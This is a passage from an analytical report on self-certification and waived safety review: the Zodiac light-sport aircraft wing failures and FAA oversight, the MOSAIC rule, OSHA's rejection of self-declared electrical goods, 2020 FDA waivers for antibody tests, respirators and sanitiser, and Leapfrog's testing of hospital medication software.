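That May, the FAA (2010) reported that most of the 30 facilities could not fully show that they were able to meet certain standards. Some makers lacked basic quality control, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors often assembled aircraft without using the maker's procedures. The people the FAA had authorised to issue airworthiness certificates knew too little about the rules. The agency concluded that issuing certificates solely on makers' statements "should be reconsidered".

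Like the gaps in record vendors' usability reports, these findings concern evidence more than the products. In Plane & Pilot's *LAMA* (2010), the makers' trade association, the Light Aircraft Manufacturers Association (LAMA), described the problems as mainly paperwork. The FAA was 93% confident that its sample represented the whole industry, but this figure is hard to interpret without a margin of error. The visits do establish that in many cases neither the FAA nor the maker could have proved a signed statement true.

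AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report* describes how the industry responded by drafting an audit standard. LAMA offered optional audits for about $7,000 each. Flying's *FAA Challenges Whether All LSA Builders Meet Standards* reports that the FAA's recommendations were only advisory because the agency had no authority to police the industry. That probably overstates the FAA's weakness, since the agency issues the airworthiness certificates and can refuse them.

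### A wing weaker than its maker declared

The Zodiac CH 601 XL is a two-seat, single-engine aeroplane. Aircraft Manufacturing and Design (AMD) sold it ready to fly as a light-sport aircraft, and Zenith Aircraft sold it as a kit for amateurs to build. Between February 2006 and March 2009, six Zodiacs broke up in flight, four in the United States and two in Europe, killing ten people. AviationPros' *NTSB Asks FAA to Prohibit Further Flight of Light Sport Airplane* reproduces the list of these accidents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

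Two of the accident aircraft were factory-built light-sport models, according to a letter from the board in Plane & Pilot's *NTSB*. Amateur-built aircraft do not have to meet any design standard, so not all of the crashes were failures of self-declaration. However, the kit and factory versions had the same wing, so a design review of the factory model could have exposed a fault in both.

In 2009 FAA engineers redid the Zodiac maker's calculations. The FAA's *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) estimates that the maker had designed the wing for loads 20 to 25% below what the ASTM standard required for a 1,320-pound aircraft. Tests in the Czech Republic and Germany supported this conclusion.

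The maker made three ordinary errors. It assumed that lift follows a perfect ellipse along the wing, a textbook simplification that does not satisfy the standard. It also assumed 15-gallon fuel tanks, although its own drawings showed 12-gallon ones. The weight of fuel in the wings counteracts some of the lift, so the extra fuel lowered the calculated bending loads by about 4%. Finally, it misread a clause on combining bending and twisting loads, and cut both by a quarter when it should have cut only the bending. The maker later accepted the FAA's position on all three points.

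The maker continued to dispute other points, including the manoeuvring speed. This is the highest speed at which a pilot can pull back hard on the stick without overloading the wing. At stall speed, the slowest speed for level flight, the wing can lift just the aircraft's own weight, a load of 1 g. The lift it can produce rises with the square of speed, so

maximum load in g = (V ÷ Vₛ)²

where V is the airspeed and Vₛ the stall speed. The Zodiac's limit was 4 g, which makes the correct manoeuvring speed twice the stall speed. After correcting the maker's flight data for air temperature, the FAA put the stall speed at 41 knots and the manoeuvring speed at 82. The maker had set it at 90. At 90 knots a pilot could reach (90 ÷ 41)², or about 4.8 g.

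The standard also requires a safety factor of 1.5, so a wing with a 4 g limit should hold up to 6 g. If the design loads were 20 to 25% too low, the wing would hold only 4.5 to 4.8 g by a rough calculation. A pilot who obeyed the published manoeuvring speed could therefore have come close to breaking it.

Most of these problems came from failing to meet the standard, so a better standard would not have prevented them. A competent outside engineer with the drawings would probably have noticed at least the problem with the fuel tanks.

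### What the standard lacked on flutter

Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration. A gust bends the wing, which moves the aileron (the hinged panel that rolls the aircraft), and this changes the lift and bends the wing further. Above a certain speed, the vibration can grow until the wing breaks. Designers usually prevent this with a stiff wing and counterweights that balance the aileron. The Zodiac had no counterweights and relied on tight control cables.

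ASTM's *Standard Specification for Design and Performance of a Light Sport Airplane* (2010) allowed a maker to show freedom from flutter by flight testing alone. A pilot had to try to induce flutter at speeds up to the fastest test dive and observe none. The standard did not require a calculation or a ground vibration test to measure how the structure responds. Such a flight test shows that one aircraft did not flutter with its cables at one tension, but it provides little evidence about the next aircraft built, or the same one after its cables have slackened.

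FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB called the ASTM standards "deficient". Zenith maintained that flutter would not occur if owners adjusted the cables properly. The FAA found that the factory had not recorded cable tensions in the build file the agency examined. AMD had no written procedure for setting them, and a single production manager did or supervised the work. The maker's main protection against flutter depended on a setting that nobody could check afterwards.

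More analysis might not have settled the question. The maker hired a university in Hamburg, which found no flutter with ordinary methods but warned that more complex ones might show it. An engineer writing for a group of Zodiac builders found two kinds of flutter within the permitted speeds, but did not have the ground test data. The FAA concluded that flutter had played a part in the break-ups but could not tell whether it started them or followed some earlier bending of the wing.

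### Who could ground the aircraft

The FAA looked into the first crash in 2006 and found no clear cause. It later attributed the accidents to pilots who flew too fast, overloaded or in rough air. European regulators acted sooner than the FAA. According to CAA New Zealand (2009), the Dutch authority grounded every Zodiac of this model, factory-built or home-built, on 24 October 2008, 40 days after a fatal crash in the Netherlands. Britain and Germany also grounded it that month, though Germany later let it fly within tighter limits.

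On 14 April 2009 the NTSB urged the FAA to do the same. The FAA refused in July. Its administrator, Randolph Babbitt, wrote that the agency "lacks adequate justification" because the Zodiac's safety record resembled that of other light-sport aircraft, FlightGlobal reported.

On 6 November another Zodiac broke up over Arkansas, killing its pilot, who had built it from a kit. The location data in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* show a gentle climb at 100 knots and no sharp manoeuvres during the flight. The board blamed aileron flutter, which it traced to a weak, flexible wing and the missing counterweights. These findings are hard to reconcile with the FAA's earlier view that pilots had caused the break-ups by misusing the aircraft.

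The next day, AMD issued a safety directive requiring owners of factory-built Zodiacs to strengthen the wing and fit aileron counterweights before flying again. Britain's Light Aircraft Association had designed and flight tested the modification. On 12 November the FAA stopped issuing airworthiness certificates to unmodified Zodiacs of every kind. Owners of amateur-built Zodiacs already in service could still lawfully ignore the directive, as AVweb's *New Zodiac In-Flight Break-up Shows FAA/NTSB Rift* explains, although the FAA and the maker urged them to comply.

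In a September 2009 test of the repair, a strengthened wing withstood loads about 5% below what the FAA estimated the standard required, but its attachment bolts bent. The FAA asked for further tests of the final design and a full flutter investigation.

The FAA's reviewers acknowledged that they would probably have ordered repairs themselves if the aircraft had held a type certificate. Under the light-sport rule they relied on the maker, which still blamed cable adjustment. Nearly four years passed between the first American break-up and the directive. The FAA is partly to blame for the delay, because it could have stopped issuing new certificates in 2008, when three European regulators had already acted.

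Self-certification also depends on the maker staying in business. The NTSB found that separate businesses handled the Zodiac's design rights, parts, kits and finished aircraft. By April 2011, one of the firms that had finished factory aircraft had closed, and another company had taken over the work. When a small firm closes without a successor, nobody is left to issue directives, and injured families have few assets to claim.

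### How quickly the committee amended its standards

The FAA and the NTSB both sent ASTM specific requests. The table shows what followed.

| Problem they raised in 2009–10 | Change to the standards |
|---|---|
| Unclear pilot handbooks | New handbook standard, compulsory for new aircraft from November 2011 |
| Stick too light near the load limit, so a pilot can overload the wing easily | Minimum force of 70 newtons (about 16 pounds) by the March 2013 edition |
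| Confusing definition of manoeuvring speed | New "operating manoeuvring speed" by the March 2013 edition |
| Flutter | Same clause in the March 2013 edition; a separate standard in December 2022, for faster aircraft only |

Sources: ASTM standards and announcements.

The dates in ASTM (2011) put the handbook change about two and a half years after the NTSB's request. The stick-force rule appears in ASTM's *Standard Specification for Design and Performance of a Light Sport Airplane* (2013), less than four years after the request. That is reasonably fast for a volunteer committee but slow for owners of an aircraft that might be dangerous.

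Flutter was the most serious of the four problems, and it took longest to address. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Aeroelasticity Requirements for a Light Sport Airplane* (2022) requires flight tests together with either a proper analysis or a check against set limits on stiffness and balance. It would have been much more demanding for the Zodiac than the old clause was. But it covers only aeroplanes that can exceed 120 knots in level flight, and 120 knots was the legal speed limit for American light-sport aircraft when ASTM approved it. Rian Johnson, president of the aircraft maker Van's Aircraft, said in ASTM's *Aeroelasticity Requirements* that the standard would allow makers to build faster aircraft. The industry wanted faster aircraft, so it had a commercial reason to write this standard, but it had less reason to impose the same tests on slower models already on sale.

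An earlier proposal shows that a committee can stall even when its members agree. In January 2004 the committee voted on whether to require 100 hours of flight testing for each combination of airframe, engine and propeller before a maker could sell it. The proposal failed because some members thought it belonged in the design standard instead of the quality standard. According to ASTM's *Revision of F2245-07 Standard Specification for Design and Performance* (2007), members broadly agreed that they needed such a rule, but nobody finished the work. They reopened it in August 2007. The record lists seven ballots after that, and the first four ended in a withdrawal or a decision to vote again.

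Even a prompt amendment takes time to reach aircraft, because the FAA has to accept each revision and usually lets makers partway through certification finish under the old text. For one group of revisions in 2022, this overlap lasted until April 2023.

### Accident rates

In July 2009 Babbitt said at an air show that factory-built light-sport aircraft had accident rates comparable with those in the rest of general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. FlightGlobal (2009) reported the remark without figures. According to the review team's charter in the FAA's *Zodiac Appendix*, the agency did not intend light-sport aircraft to match the safety of type-certificated ones.

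A fair comparison would need the hours each group flies, and even then it would take years to reveal a difference. In early 2010 the register held about 1,100 factory-built light-sport aircraft. If each flew 100 hours a year and the category had one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, the fleet would have about one fatal accident a year. At twice that rate it would have about two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference for several years running.

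Pilots also differ between the groups. Light-sport aircraft attract people with a sport pilot certificate, which takes less training than a private licence. A higher accident rate could therefore reflect the pilots rather than the design. The design could also be weaker despite a similar rate if owners mostly flew short trips in good weather.

The overall accident rate is a poor guide to design faults, because most accidents in small aircraft result from how people fly them, and a few structural failures in one model barely change the average. The FAA mistakenly cited the Zodiac's ordinary safety record as a reason not to ground it. Six break-ups with similar damage were strong evidence of a fault, whatever the total number of accidents.

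AVweb's *Safety Updates* reports that 27% of accidents in amateur-built aircraft in 2008 were fatal, ten percentage points more than in type-certificated aircraft. These figures do not measure the safety of light-sport aircraft, because amateur-built aircraft do not have to meet the light-sport standards. They also measure how often accidents are fatal, not how often they happen.

### The 2025 extension

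After the Zodiac case, the FAA watched the category more closely. It produced yearly reports on the continued safety of light-sport aircraft from 2014 to 2017, and in 2017 it produced a guide to safety partnerships with their makers. It continued to rely on the maker's statement rather than requiring an outside finding. In July 2025, it extended this approach to a much wider range of aircraft through the Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule.

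According to DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025), the rule removes the old weight limit on light-sport aircraft, allows up to four seats in aeroplanes, and opens the category to more types of aircraft and some paid aerial work. The FAA's proposal, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), argued that performance-based requirements, which set a result and leave the method to the maker, would keep up with new technology without compromising safety. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* (2025) cites "20 years of safety data" to justify the looser rules.

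In *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, the FAA hopes that better light-sport aircraft will draw buyers away from aircraft that face even less checking, such as amateur-built ones. Someone who buys a factory-built light-sport aeroplane instead of assembling a kit probably gains some safety, since its maker at least has to follow a standard and issue directives.

Buyers may also substitute light-sport aircraft for type-certificated ones. A flying school that would have bought a type-certificated trainer may now choose a four-seat light-sport aircraft, whose design no regulator has reviewed. The experience the FAA cites comes mostly from two-seat aircraft with a weight limit of 1,320 pounds, so it is weaker evidence about the safety of heavier, faster aircraft that carry more passengers. An error in a load calculation could kill twice as many people in a four-seat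 aircraft as in a two-seat one.

According to the FAA, the changes to pilot rules took effect in October 2025 and those to aircraft certification on 24 July 2026. Makers now declare compliance with a new set of ASTM standards for each type of aircraft, listed in the FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft*. The certification changes have been in effect for little more than four months, too short a time for accident data to show whether the wider category is as safe as the old one.

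### Electrical goods

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) considered letting manufacturers certify their own electrical products but rejected the idea. Under its rules, employers may use many kinds of electrical equipment only if an independent laboratory has tested and certified them. OSHA recognises and audits these laboratories, and it still charges them fees for this, so the system costs taxpayers little.

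In the European Union, makers of most electrical products that run on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current can declare for themselves that the products meet the requirements (EC&M, *Fair Trade*, 2009). The European Commission asked the United States to accept such declarations for workplace equipment, which would have made exporting easier. OSHA (2008) asked the public for evidence on the proposal, and in December 2010 it announced that it would not start work on a rule to allow it (OSHA, 2010).

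OSHA's head, David Michaels, called the existing system reliable and cost-effective and said the comments gave no compelling reason to abandon it, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted change, and OSHA did not show that self-declared goods cause more injuries. Self-declaration also moves the cost of checking to the government, because officials must find and test dangerous products already on sale, as EHS Today's *OSHA Will Not Adopt EU's SDoC System* points out. American manufacturers of light-sport aircraft have certified their own products without a comparable programme of routine testing after sale.

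American electrical manufacturers supported OSHA's decision. Their association, NEMA, had argued for independent certification in its comments, according to EC&M's *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA*. Its members may value a check that protects the reputation of electrical goods. Like the established record vendors, they also had little to gain from a change that would help their rivals, in this case European ones.

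Market surveys could in principle show whether self-declared goods are more dangerous, but many were paid for by companies that sell independent tests and so gain if self-declared goods do badly. Selection can also distort these surveys, as it can comparisons of deregulated devices with reviewed ones. Makers who pay for an independent test may already be more careful, and cheap goods from unknown sellers may make up much of the self-declared group.

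A better survey would compare products of the same type and price, bought at random from shops and tested by a laboratory that did not know which ones had certificates. It would report dangerous faults separately from missing labels, since both count as non-compliance. A government or consumer group could pay for it and publish every result, including those for products that passed.

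## Emergency waivers in 2020: antibody tests, respirators and hand sanitiser

Between February and August 2020 the US government loosened its checks on several products that the pandemic had made scarce. New sellers arrived within weeks, and for antibody tests and respirators a government laboratory then tested the products. Such direct evidence about the products is rare when certification is withdrawn.

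### The cost of waiting for authorisation

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product on less evidence than usual. An emergency use authorisation requires only a reasonable belief that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. On 4 February 2020, the health secretary allowed the FDA to issue these authorisations for COVID-19 tests.

At first, requiring authorisation did harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the only authorised test for active infection, and for weeks many public health laboratories could not get it to work. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that the FDA was slow to realise how little testing was being done. One developer told the inspectors that until 29 February the obstacles were too great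 for it even to apply.

On that date the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests once they had notified the agency, as long as they applied for authorisation later. Reviewers were also short of time, because the FDA's microbiology staff normally handle about 100 applications a year for such tests and by spring were receiving more than 100 a month.

### Antibody tests without review

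The FDA went further for antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection in the blood. They cannot show whether someone is infected now, so the agency thought errors would matter less, and it wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. Under a policy of 16 March, a maker could sell an antibody test without authorisation if it validated the test, notified the FDA and included warnings with the results. The warnings had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result could not diagnose or rule out an infection.

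The FDA expected expert buyers to take the place of its reviewers. Its policy covered only laboratories that the government had certified to run complex tests, and tests for homes and most doctors' offices still needed authorisation. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, a statement by the senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren, reports that several laboratories validated commercial tests themselves and used the ones that suited their purpose.

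The antibody test market grew too fast for this to be enough. According to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA by the end of March and 164 by the end of April. In early May only 12 antibody tests had authorisation. Some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests or that the tests could diagnose COVID-19. MedTech Dive reports that false claims and falsified data were much more common among antibody tests than among diagnostic tests, and that more of the antibody test firms were reselling products made by others, usually abroad.

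Sellers of unauthorised tests also had no duty to report accuracy problems, because the FDA imposes that duty as a condition of authorisation. As with exempt medical software, waiving the review meant losing the reports of failures too.

### What the National Cancer Institute found

In the spring the FDA and other agencies helped the National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up independent testing. The NCI's laboratory tested each product on 30 blood samples known to contain antibodies to the virus and 80 without them. All 80 were taken before 2020, so none could have come from anyone who had had COVID-19. FDA officials told the inspectors that, to their knowledge, the government had never before tested such products itself to make regulatory decisions.

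The table gives results for six products, chosen to show the range. The fourth column shows how often a positive result would be right if 5% of the people tested had antibodies.

| Test | Positive samples detected | Negative samples wrongly flagged | Positive results that would be right | Status with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Architect | 27 of 30 | 0 of 80 | 100% | Authorised |
| TBG Biotechnology | 28 of 30 | 4 of 80 | 50% | Authorised |
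| Wondfo, April 2020 batch | 30 of 30 | 0 of 80 | 100% | Withdrawn by the maker |
| Chembio | 23 of 28 | 15 of 80 | 19% | Authorisation revoked |
| Shanghai Fosun | 11 of 30 | 4 of 80 | 28% | Withdrawn by the maker |
| Nantong Egens | 23 of 30 | 40 of 80 | 8% | Removed from the FDA's list |

Source: FDA, combined results for all the antibodies that each product detects.

The Egens product gave positive results for half of the samples that contained no antibodies. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for tests that the NCI had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. That fraction applies only to the products that the NCI examined, some of which were never sold in the United States.

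Two results in the table complicate the case for review. Chembio's test had passed the FDA's emergency review before the agency revoked its authorisation, so a review based on the maker's own data could also let a poor test through. The Wondfo test had a perfect score, but its maker still withdrew it. Removing review had let in good products as well as bad ones, and some of the good ones left the market when review returned.

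The panel was also small. A test with a false-positive rate of nearly 5% could, by chance, give correct results on all 80 negative samples. For Abbott's test, the share of positive results that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 100%. The NCI could reliably identify very bad tests but not easily rank the good ones.

### Why small errors mattered

When few people have had a disease, even a fairly accurate test produces many false positives. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without antibodies whom it correctly clears. Suppose that sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95% and 5% of the population has antibodies. Among 10,000 people:

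- 500 have antibodies, and the test detects 450 of them
- 9,500 do not, and the test wrongly flags 475 of them

Of the 925 positive results, 475 are false, which is 51%. In general,

share of positives that are false = (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − s) + p × r]

where p is the share of people with antibodies, s the specificity and r the sensitivity. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false share to 17%. Leaving the test alone and using it where 20% of people have antibodies cuts it to 18%.

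The 90% and 95% figures are also the minimums the FDA recommended when it tightened the rules in May. A test could therefore meet the restored standard and still be wrong about half of the people it flagged. Shah and Shuren acknowledged this and suggested that some people take a second test. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 405 of the 450 true positives and about 24 of the 475 false ones would test positive again, so about 6% of the repeat positives would be false.

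Someone who got a false positive on an antibody test might wrongly believe that they had recovered from COVID-19 and were immune, and might then stop taking precautions. Even a correct positive result could mislead, since nobody yet knew whether antibodies protected people, or for how long.

The FDA had justified its policy partly by the value of antibody tests for research on how far the virus had spread. That use tolerates errors better, but only if researchers know how large the errors are. In the example, 9.25% of people test positive although only 5% have antibodies. A researcher who knows the false-positive rate can correct for it:

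(9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 5%

If the maker claims a specificity of 99% but the true figure is 95%, the researcher subtracts 1 percentage point for false positives instead of 5 and concludes that 9.3% of people have had the virus, nearly twice the real number. An unreviewed test with an unreliable label was therefore a problem even for the purpose the FDA intended.

### Seven weeks to a reversal

The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May 2020, seven weeks after it began. Commercial makers had ten business days to request authorisation and submit their data, and could keep selling while the FDA reviewed the request. By 1 February 2021 the agency had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which lets officials stop their products at the border.

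Seven weeks was too short for lawsuits to have any effect, since large device cases take years. A person misled by a false positive would also have had trouble tracing a later infection to the test. Many sellers were reselling foreign products and had little to lose.

Insurers did not act as a check either. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the government required them to cover antibody tests without charge to patients, even for uses that the science did not support. Government officials were meanwhile promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. The policy assumed that buyers would be cautious experts, but official promotion and free coverage created demand from people without that caution or expertise.

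Academic researchers quickly evaluated antibody tests. *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman, 2020) compared a dozen tests side by side and found specificities from 84% to 100%. The comparison can guide laboratories that read it, but it covered a small fraction of the market and could not remove any test from sale.

Test evaluations and political pressure both seem to have led the FDA to bring back review. The NCI had sent the FDA results for 13 test kits by 4 May, and Shah and Shuren mention poor performance in independent evaluation among the reasons for the change. RAPS's *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests* (2020) reports the decision alongside criticism from a House oversight subcommittee. It is unclear from the sources which mattered more, but without the measurements the critics would have had much weaker evidence.

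### The lessons that FDA officials drew

In February 2021 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March 2020 policy was flawed. Given what they had since learned, they said, they would not have let the tests on to the market without review. They accepted that other forces may have driven the flood of products, but held that their policy "allowed it to happen". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints long extracts from their article.

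Regulators have an interest in concluding that regulation is necessary, but these two were criticising their own agency's decision, and the inspector general independently reached a similar view.

They also recommended that the government build the capacity to test products before the next outbreak. This may be the more useful lesson, because makers in early 2020 struggled to find blood samples from recovered patients, and many could not have validated a test properly even if they had wanted to. A public laboratory with a stock of samples would make review faster and cheaper, so the FDA would not have to choose between a slow review and none.

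Publishing the results without banning anything might have achieved part of the same effect, since laboratories could have avoided the worst tests, but it would probably not have stopped sellers who were already lying about FDA approval. Firms' experience also mattered. In the inspector general's survey of test developers, 20 of the 22 that had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary FDA review before the pandemic received authorisation for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 that had no experience of the FDA. Some of that gap reflects skill with paperwork, but the emergency drew in many firms that had never had to prove that a medical product worked.

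### Imported respirators

Disposable respirators for American health workers normally need approval from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Its laboratory checks that an N95 respirator stops at least 95% of very small particles. Hospitals were running out, so on 3 April 2020 the FDA authorised certain respirators from China that lacked this approval. A maker could qualify with an approval it already held for another model, another country's approval of the product, or an independent laboratory's report showing that the product met a recognised standard.

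NIOSH then tested samples of the imports. By early May about 60% of the 67 types it had tested let through more particles than the American standard allows. On 7 May the FDA stopped accepting laboratory reports as sufficient evidence, and its list of authorised makers in China fell from about 80 to 14.

For these respirators, the FDA had replaced its usual check with a weaker one that relied on documents nobody verified before the products arrived. The maker chose the laboratory and the samples, so a good test report did not guarantee that later respirators would match the ones tested. Hospital staff cannot see how well a respirator filters, so ordinary use would not have revealed poor filtration.

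The tested types were not a random sample, however, and NIOSH measured filtration but not how well each model fitted a face. A respirator that stops 85% of particles fails the standard but may still protect a nurse better than a loose surgical mask or a respirator on its fifth day of use. The authorisation may have saved lives on balance in April, when there were few alternatives, and may have become harder to defend as supplies improved.

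### Hand sanitiser

Alcohol-based hand sanitiser is a non-prescription drug that firms can sell without FDA approval if they use permitted ingredients and follow drug manufacturing rules. In March 2020 the FDA announced that it would not enforce some of those manufacturing rules against pharmacists, distilleries and other new producers that followed a recipe of ethanol or isopropyl alcohol, glycerol, hydrogen peroxide and water.

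That June, the FDA began warning the public about sanitisers containing methanol, an alcohol that can cause blindness and death. The CDC identified 15 people in Arizona and New Mexico who went to hospital with methanol poisoning in May and June after swallowing sanitiser. Four of them died.

These deaths were not simply a result of the relaxed policy. The recipe did not allow methanol, and the products that the FDA first warned about, which came from a manufacturer in Mexico, were illegal with or without the policy. The shortage that led the FDA to relax its rules also made shops and consumers willing to buy unfamiliar brands, so bad products would probably have sold anyway. The policy may still have made them harder to notice, because new brands had become normal.

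Border checks eventually worked. The FDA tested sanitiser imported from Mexico between April and December 2020 and found that 84% of samples broke its rules. In January 2021 it put all alcohol-based sanitiser from Mexico on import alert. The relaxed policy for new producers ended on 31 December 2021, after supplies had recovered.

### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

Many hospital and commercial laboratories develop tests for their own use. The FDA had long exercised enforcement discretion over these laboratory-developed tests, so a hospital could normally start using one without FDA review. The emergency declaration temporarily required laboratories to get authorisation for their own COVID-19 tests, though they still didn't need it for their own influenza tests.

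Seven laboratories used the policy of 29 February in its first week. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three had problems with test design or validation. The FDA then analysed 125 authorisation requests for laboratory-developed diagnostic tests and found design or validation problems in 82 (66%).

A test with a validation problem may still have given patients correct results, because the laboratory may simply have used too few samples or the wrong kind in its study. The inspector general could not determine the effect on public health. But tests with these problems stayed in use for the weeks or months between a laboratory's notification and the FDA's review, and without the review nobody outside the laboratory would have learned about the problems.

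In August 2020 HHS ended required review of laboratory-developed tests, calling the rules duplicative because a separate federal programme already certifies the laboratories. That programme checks whether a laboratory is competent and runs its tests properly, but not whether a new test gives medically useful answers. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, a case study of the market, notes that certified laboratories vary greatly in size and capacity. It argues that ending review would do little to increase the supply of antibody tests, because the bottlenecks were in commercial products.

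HHS reversed the order in November 2021. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) supported a permanent solution through the VALID Act, a bill to improve the regulation of all clinical tests, but Congress did not pass it. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its enforcement discretion over four years. Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. It held that a test that a laboratory designs and performs is a professional service, outside the FDA's power over devices.

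FDA review of antibody tests returned in seven weeks, but review of laboratory-developed tests did not return permanently. This may be partly because laboratories had worked without FDA review for decades, so they had an established practice and a legal argument to defend. The evidence against their tests was also less vivid, since a politician can more easily use a table of failed products with the makers' names than a count of validation problems.

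### The attempt to make the waivers permanent

On 15 January 2021, five days before the change of administration, HHS moved to make some of the pandemic waivers permanent, describing its aim as a "data-based regulatory process". It immediately exempted seven types of medical glove from 510(k) clearance and proposed exempting 83 Class II device types and one unclassified type. Mullen (2021), a lawyer who writes on FDA matters, noted that the devices ranged from thermometers to ventilators and had only a pandemic waiver in common.

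According to Covington's *HHS Publishes Notice Exempting Devices from Premarket Review* (2021), HHS looked at reports from November 2010 to November 2020 in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, for 184 device types covered by 13 waiver policies. If a type had no reports, or in many cases no reports of deaths, HHS concluded that premarket review was unnecessary.

The waivers began in the spring of 2020, so they covered at most nine of the 121 months. For the rest of the period, firms could not normally sell these devices without clearance. A clean record from those years would be expected either if review worked or if the devices were harmless, so it cannot show that review was unnecessary.

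The new administration withdrew the proposal on 16 April. FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) gives the reasons:

- A low count may mean only that few people use the device or that users do not report problems.
- HHS proposed to exempt 50 device types because they had no reports of deaths, and ignored injuries and malfunctions. One of these types had 52 injury reports and 13 malfunction reports.
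- Injury reports say little about whether a device works. An inaccurate heart or seizure monitor can lead a doctor to the wrong decision without anyone filing a report.
- HHS ignored recalls and the criteria that the FDA has applied to such exemptions since 1998.
- The notice contained mismatched product names and codes, so readers could not always tell which devices it would exempt.

By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n uses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A device used 3,000 times without a death could still kill one patient in 1,000. Without figures on use, HHS could not tell whether a product had no recorded deaths because it was safe or because it was rarely used.

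The proposal also went further than the waivers it was presented as continuing. The pandemic policy on ventilators, for example, let firms make limited changes to FDA-cleared devices if the changes created no undue risk. The notice would have exempted whole device types, including a ventilator for home use, without stated limits. Even a perfect safety record under the waivers would have shown only that modest changes to familiar machines were safe.

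The FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted or informed it before publishing the notice. Staff at its device centre identified the problems afterwards, and outsiders sent dozens of comments and questions. Because the 84 exemptions were still proposals, the government could cancel them before any firm had relied on them. The glove exemption had already taken effect, so the FDA had to publish a separate notice, *Medical Devices; Class I Surgeon's and Patient Examination Gloves* (2021), asking for comments on restoring the requirement.

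## Whether buyers, payers and insurers took over the checking

The FDA's antibody test policy relied on expert laboratories to reject bad tests, but many buyers could not tell which tests were bad. A buyer can replace a certifier only if it has the expertise to assess the product, access to the evidence about it, and enough bargaining power to change the seller's terms or walk away. It also needs a reason to care about harm to others, because the buyer is often not the person at risk, as when a hospital chooses software whose failures harm patients.

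Buyers that meet all these conditions may still check too little, because each one ignores how useful its findings would be to the others. Suppose 400 hospitals use the same sepsis model, a sound test of it costs $100,000, and each hospital would avoid $60,000 of losses by knowing the result. No hospital will pay for the test on its own, although one shared test would help the group avoid $24 million of losses.

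### A shared test of hospital software

Large American employers pay for much of their workers' hospital care, and some of them have shared the cost of checking drug-ordering software through the Leapfrog Group. Leapfrog's test of the software is part of a free, voluntary survey of hospitals, and Leapfrog publishes the results.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A hospital enters imaginary patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into the record system it uses for real ones. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes whether the system gives a warning, blocks the order or accepts it. Some of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of these come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system catches.

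A hospital could get a perfect score by setting its software to warn about everything, so the test includes harmless orders that should produce no warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose software warns about too many of these, or that take more than six hours to finish the test. Leapfrog also does not tell a hospital which orders its software missed, except those likely to kill a patient. That makes it harder to prepare only for the test, as the government accused eClinicalWorks of doing.

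| Type of dangerous order | Caught in 2009 | Caught in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, which also need the patient's age, diagnosis or laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug to which the patient is allergic | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

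Source: Classen and colleagues, average hospital scores.

After ten years, the average hospital's software still accepted about a third of the dangerous orders without a warning, and two-thirds of those that conflicted with the patient's diagnosis. The averages also come from different groups of hospitals, since 157 took the test in 2009 and 1,812 in 2018. Hospitals that volunteer for the test probably care more about safety than those that do not, so the national average was likely worse.

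The scores measure warnings, not injuries. In an earlier study that Classen and colleagues cite, hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five-point rise in the score. At that rate, the improvement since 2009 would have prevented about nine injuries per 100 admissions, which seems too many for warnings alone to explain. Hospitals with better software settings probably also have better pharmacists and procedures.

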